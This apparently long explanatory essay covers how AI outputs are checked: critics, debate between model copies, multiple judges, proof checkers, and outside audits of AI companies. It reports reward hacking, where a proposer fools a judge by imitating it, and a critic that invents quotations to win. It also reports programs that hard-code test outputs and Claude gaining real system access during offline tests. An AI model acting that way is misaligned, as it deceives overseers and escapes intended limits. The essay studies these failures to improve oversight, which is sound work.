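A critic that invents some faults can still be useful if someone checks its claims. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on answers that a human reviewer had rated flawless. In 24 percent of the cases where it reported a problem, a person who read its criticism agreed that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second reviewers who had no criticism to read lowered the ratings of such answers that much only 6 percent of the time. The comparison somewhat favors CriticGPT, because the 24 percent covers only answers in which it had reported a problem.

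The right penalty for a false alarm depends on who has to deal with it. Trębacz and colleagues value a comment on code as

chance it is right × cost saved − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose catching a bug saves a programmer 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment is then worth making if it has at least a 21 percent chance of being right. No programmer has to read the comments during training, so Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms from the checker at that stage.

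A bonus or penalty doesn't give the checker knowledge it lacks. In a test on known bugs, OpenAI's code reviewer found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in code written by Codex, which uses the same underlying model as the reviewer. When the reviewer had less time to think, its performance also fell faster on Codex's code than on human-written code. A shared blind spot would produce this pattern, but so would Codex's bugs being harder to find.

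### Debate between copies of one model

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed giving the checker an interest opposed to the proposer's. Two copies of a model argue in front of a judge, and one wins only if the other loses. The copies train by playing against each other, as the program AlphaZero did to learn the board game Go. A novice who can't tell whether AlphaZero's move is good can ask a second copy for the best reply, let the two play to the end and see which wins.

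The same approach can reduce a huge claim to a small one. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are between 1 and a million. She must also state how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then does the same for that half. After about 20 rounds they are arguing over a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

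This works only if Bob knows where the error is. If both copies believe that 1 is a prime number, Bob has nothing to dispute and the wrong total stands. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which may be true but doesn't apply to a mistake that both debaters believe, because neither is lying. The rules also let both debaters give the same answer, in which case the judge may hear no disagreement.

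In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a single Gemini model to play two roles: Alice, who solved a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticised the solution. A weaker Gemini model then voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. If six votes went to Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

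Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge by adding comments that imitated the judge or a critic. By 60 percent of the way through training, she did this in almost every solution, and her reward rose while her accuracy fell. With Bob, accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7 percent, which was slightly higher than the peak of 72.6 percent without him. A model trained directly on the true answers reached 77.3 percent, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap.

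Bob came from the same model as Alice, so the improvement didn't require a checker from another developer. In preliminary tests, Kenton and colleagues also tried critics they hadn't trained alongside Alice, but using them worked no better than having no critic. This suggests the opposing reward mattered more than having a second reader.

Bob had an interest in winning whether or not Alice's solution was correct. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but training taught him to attack them anyway. With an even weaker judge, he made up quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply helped that judge. When his criticism could be any length, Bob won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

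They also trained Bob with the true answers, in two ways. When they rewarded him for reaching the correct verdict himself, he learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. So part of the problem was the judge. Even a checker that sees a fault and is rewarded for reporting it may fail to convince whoever makes the decision.

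Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps, without training any models. In each of five pairings, a stronger model both answered coding or logic problems and criticised the answers, and a weaker model judged them. In three pairings, the share of wrong answers that the judge approved was 7 to 10 percentage points lower with the critic than when the proposer argued its case alone. In the other two, the critic made no difference.

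The critic helped where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts from one failed pairing. Without a critic, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 percent of them. With a critic, this fell to between 16 and 31 percent, because the judge often just summarised the critic's opinion. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but before relying on a critic, a developer can measure whether it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and whether the judge checks what it says.

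When the critics made mistakes, they usually approved a wrong answer rather than inventing an objection. A critic that shared the proposer's blind spots would make this kind of mistake, but so would a lenient one. A second round of speeches hardly changed the verdicts.

People may be better judges of such debates, as the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) indicates. The paper also describes earlier work showing that a dishonest debater can win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, and suggests that a more varied jury may reduce this risk.

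### Several judges as the reward

A developer can also have several judges score the proposer during training. Using a larger proposer doesn't remove the need for better judging. Mahmoud and colleagues used their weak medical judge to train models twice and more than four times the size of their small model, and the share of false credit grew by about as much as it had in the small one.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a small Qwen model with judges from different developers. Simply averaging the judges' scores didn't work well. The model scored 29.6 out of 100 on HealthBench when trained with a Gemini judge, 33.8 with a DeepSeek judge, and 30.7 with the average of the two.

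Averaging the judges' scores still rewards a trick that fools only one of them. Suppose a plain answer gets 3 out of 5 from both judges, while a trick gets 5 from one and 2 from the other. The trick averages 3.5, so training favours it. Liu and colleagues therefore removed the influence of answers on which the judges strongly disagreed, about 5 percent of the total. This raised the HealthBench score to 34.7. The best combination used DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini as judges, gave more weight to whichever was more confident, and reached 36.4, compared with 33.9 for the best model trained with a single judge.

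These gains may not be reliable. Liu and colleagues chose the cut-off for disagreement using 1,000 questions from HealthBench itself. On those questions, dropping 2 percent of answers instead of 5 lowered the score from 33.0 to 27.3, which was worse than dropping none. On a science test, the advantage over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

The method also can't detect a blind spot the judges share, because they won't disagree about it. It can even discard a useful warning. If only one judge spots dangerous medical advice, the disagreement removes the answer from training, so the model isn't penalised for it.

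### Paying proposer and checker together

In Kenton and colleagues' debates, Alice and Bob's rewards always add up to 1, so they can't both gain by fooling the judge. If the developer instead gave each of them Alice's share of the votes, both would benefit from every false approval, just as a kickback lets a diagnostician and a supplier both profit from a false diagnosis.

The same thing happens when the checker decides which work to approve. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the proposer and checker each earn 1 point for every answer the checker approves. A perfectly accurate checker earns them 70 points each, and one that approves everything earns them 100 each. A checker from another developer might recognise more of the wrong answers at first, but training on this reward would still teach it to approve them.

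Sharing a reward isn't harmful in itself. If both parties gain 1 point for each right answer approved and lose 1 for each wrong one, the accurate checker still earns each of them 70 points, while approving everything earns them only 40. Proposer and checker then both do best when only right answers are approved. But scoring this way requires someone to know which answers are right.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows theoretically that setting debaters against each other can produce worse learning than having them cooperate. But it finds that small errors in the verifier's feedback can cause a disproportionate loss of accuracy, so cooperation is most attractive when the final verdict is reliable. If the verdict is unreliable, two cooperating models have no reason to point out a mistake that benefits them both.

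### Checkers with no stake

Some checkers have no reward to pursue. Proof assistants such as Lean are programs that check each step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. As Shao and colleagues explain, a proof that passes is guaranteed to be correct. A proof assistant also doesn't share a language model's false beliefs, because it accepts only steps that follow from its rules.

But a proof assistant checks only the statement it receives. Suppose Claude turned the fuel-reserve rule into a formal specification and again swapped the figures for jets and piston aircraft. The proof assistant could then certify a valid proof that the program gives jets 45 minutes, as specified, even though the program would break the rule.

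Comparing a final answer with an answer key has a similar limit, because a model can reach the right number by flawed reasoning. Kenton and colleagues point this out, although they got their best accuracy with this method. DeepSeek trained a verifier to read whole proofs partly for this reason.

Software tests cover even less, since they try a program only on chosen inputs. A program meant to sort any list could pass by storing the right output for each list in the tests. A model rewarded for passing the tests has a reason to write such a program, even though the tests themselves receive no reward. Hiding some of the tests would make this harder.

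The tests can also be wrong. When Elasky and colleagues ran debates on another set of coding problems, the arguments exposed cases where the tests didn't match the written task, and the researchers built a corrected version. A language model can therefore help check the specification while the tests check the code. But if the same model writes the code and the tests, a false belief can end up in both.

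The table matches each design to the fault it addresses. It includes review by another developer's model, which on average catches more errors than self-checking does.

| Design | Fault it addresses | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward for confessing (Barak and colleagues) | An interest in hiding known faults | Faults the model doesn't recognise or nobody asks about |
| Reward for accurate self-assessment (Shao and colleagues) | An interest in calling flawed work correct | Faults that the verifier usually misses |
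| Meta-verifier (Shao and colleagues) | A checker's freedom to invent faults | Real faults that the checker never mentions |
| Debate between copies of one model (Kenton and colleagues) | The proposer's interest in fooling the judge | Errors that both copies believe, and bluffs that the judge believes |
| Several judges, ignoring answers they disagree on (Liu and colleagues) | Blind spots of a single judge | Blind spots that the judges share |
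| Checker from another developer | Blind spots that only the proposer's model family has | Blind spots common to both families, and errors that the checker's reward favours |
| Shared reward for approval | Neither, and it gives the checker an interest in approving | Any fault, even one that the checker can see |
| Formal proof checker | Both interests and blind spots, for the statement it checks | A statement that doesn't express what people meant |
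| Software tests | Both interests and blind spots, for the cases they cover | Untested cases and wrong expected results |

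## What changes when one company supplies both the proposer and the checker?

A company that sells a language model has an interest in the model passing its checks, though it is debatable whether the model itself can have one. The developer usually trains the model, runs the safety tests, decides what the results mean and earns money from customers who use it. This is a conflict of interest even if everyone at the company is honest, and using a different model as the checker doesn't remove it.

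In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and boasts of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom that makes AI's risks more acute. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every leading developer to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe.

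Amodei also argues that Anthropic has often put safety ahead of revenue. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews Amodei's examples, which include delaying a model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were expensive but thinks circumstances forced some of them. The choices are evidence that commercial interest doesn't always determine what Anthropic does, but an outsider can't tell from them whether it influenced a particular safety test.

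### Billing for text the customer can't count

Billing is the simplest case because it doesn't depend on the model's motives. Companies often charge for using a model by the token, a piece of text that may be a whole word or part of one. The same text can be split in more than one way, and it looks the same to the customer however it is split. If a model produces the word "overcharging" as two tokens, "over" and "charging", the company that runs it could report three, "over", "charg" and "ing".

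*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Velasco et al., 2025) shows that per-token pricing gives the provider a reason to misreport token counts. If an answer took 1,000 tokens and the provider reports 1,100, it overcharges the customer by 10 percent.

One possible safeguard is for the provider to reveal how likely its model was to choose each token, so that any sequence it reports would have to be one the model could plausibly have produced. Velasco and colleagues found that a provider can't expect to compute the longest plausible sequence in a practical amount of time, but it doesn't need to. They wrote a fast program that finds plausible sequences at least as long as the real one, and the extra revenue was higher than the cost of running it. This shows that a provider could profit from misreporting, but it isn't evidence that any provider does.

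To fix this, Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character. "Overcharging" has 12 letters however many tokens it is split into, and the customer can count the letters.

This works less well for hidden text. Many models reason at length before they answer, and a company may charge for that reasoning without showing it, so the customer can't count the characters either. Even an accurate count doesn't show whether the model needed to reason for so long, which is the problem of overtreatment. A flat price per answer would remove the gain from padding but make it profitable to cut the reasoning short.

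A second model wouldn't help with any of this, because it would receive only the answer the customer receives. An auditor with access to the provider's records could compare the bill with what the first model produced.

### Two rivals test each other's models

Safety assessments are harder to check than bills. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used the other's models through the developer API, with some of the outer safeguards relaxed so that the tests could run.

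Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. Every model except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of whether models invent facts. OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often but got more answers wrong.

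A rival has no reason to protect the other company's sales and may gain from finding faults. Despite that incentive, both companies published some results that favoured their competitor. However, two companies that expect to test each other again may be lenient, and neither has much to gain from a test that would embarrass the whole industry.

The exercise also helped with blind spots, since each company brought tests the other hadn't designed. But neither could examine how the other had trained its models or monitored them internally. The models were already on sale, so the results came too late to affect the decision to release them.

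### What METR could see

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems, has reviewed parts of the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR (2026) examined the February report's section on AI that automates research. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests. Based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, which probably made the result look more reassuring. One miscounted answer is weak evidence about anyone's motives.

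Three METR researchers reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

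METR doesn't sell Claude, so its review partly protects against Anthropic's interest in a reassuring conclusion. It protects much less against Anthropic's blind spots, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal report. They could find weak arguments in the report but couldn't search for problems Anthropic had never looked for.

Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. The veto power doesn't seem to have softened this review, which was quite critical. But if companies can veto reviews, the public can't assume that the ones it sees are typical of what evaluators write.

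In October, Anthropic began giving six people at METR nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, and it had no veto over their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report by Kanehiro Akinai (2026). In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

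Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose how much they relied on redacted material. Readers therefore have to trust METR's account of much of the evidence, which makes METR's own independence more important.

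Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to step aside. People also move between the organisations. Benton, for example, left Anthropic's safety team to join METR. A former insider knows where to look for problems, but may also have absorbed the company's assumptions. METR's criticisms make simple favouritism less likely, but they can't rule out assumptions that both sides share.

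Sharing records with an outsider can also expose a fault before the outsider reads them. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude gained access to real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be offline, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling transcripts for METR then noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The miss looks like an honest mistake, because the search was quick and Anthropic disclosed the extra incident when it found it.

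### A checker built from the model it checks

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

If Claude fails to recognise some kind of misconduct while committing it, it may also miss it in a transcript. Finding all four known incidents is some reassurance, but a search that missed 40 percent of incidents would still find all four about 13 percent of the time (0.6⁴) if its misses were independent.

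An outside assessor who used Claude for this work would face the same problem, even with no stake in Anthropic's sales. The newsletter *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues that shows how a checker can inherit a blind spot. They studied activation oracles, language models trained to read another model's internal activity and describe it in words.

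Fornasiere and colleagues took two versions of an open model, OLMo 2, one with a fixation on Italian food and the other with a fixation on military submarines. They built an oracle from each version and used both oracles to look for both fixations. Each oracle was worse at detecting the fixation it had inherited but still detected the other one, so general weakness doesn't explain the result. The same pattern appeared in 20 models that had each learned a secret word. An assessor who has to build tools from the company's own model may therefore miss the faults that the company accidentally trained into it.

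Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes Claude's review of the report's misalignment assessment. This review may catch errors, as OpenAI's reviewer does in code from the same underlying model. But the reviewer is a version of the product, and the company decides how to use its comments, so the review removes neither the conflict of interest nor the shared blind spots.

### Making outside checks compulsory

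In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law for the most advanced AI developers. It would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside the companies. It would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and give the government a way to slow development. Outside auditing mainly addresses the company's commercial interest. Evaluators with employee-level access could also help with blind spots, because they could look at records that nobody at the company had thought to show them.

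In September, Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. A law could fix this, but only if it also stopped the company from choosing its evaluator. Gujarat's compulsory audits worked badly when factories chose and paid their own auditors.

Some critics doubt that a company should help write the rules that will bind it. Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation to its own advantage. A draft bill that Anthropic had earlier shared with Congress drew a similar complaint. Mowshowitz reports that Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticized the bill because it would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government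 to block a dangerous model. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the bill better.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that even a perfectly independent auditor could be misled, because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and developers may have taught their models to do well on the existing tests. An AI evaluator who repeats a misleading test will get the same misleading result, whereas the inspectors in Gujarat could measure soot again with their own instruments.

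The Paris Call of the same month is a voluntary declaration. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not Google or Meta. The signatories commit to credible and independent outside evaluation, overseen by national authorities. But the developers themselves promise only to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing arrangements, so a company could arguably keep its promise without changing anything.

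Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French group CeSIA objected that the declaration lacks enforcement power. It contains no deadlines or penalties, and it doesn't specify who would choose the evaluators, who would pay them or what access they would have. These details determine whether an evaluator is independent of the company's interests.

The declaration also provides for common testing methods and a public collection of tests and results. This would make it harder for a company to publish only the tests on which its model does well. But if every evaluator uses the same tests, they will all miss the same faults, and developers can train their models to pass tests they have already seen.

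### Using a rival's model as the checker

A company can avoid some of its own model's blind spots by having a rival's model do the checking, as GitHub does. This also avoids judges that overrate models from their own provider. But the company still writes the checker's instructions, decides what counts as a serious fault and chooses whether to act on the verdict. Using a rival's checker also doesn't reduce any money the company would lose by delaying a release.

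Adding checkers can make this worse if the company can choose which verdict to publish. Suppose a company has an unsafe model and tries five outside checkers, each of which misses the problem 20 percent of the time. If they all have the same blind spots, they will all pass the model or all fail it, and the chance of a favourable verdict is 20 percent. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes the model is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. The company therefore gains from the diversity that should protect the public. If the model had to pass all five independent checkers, the chance of approval would be 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent.
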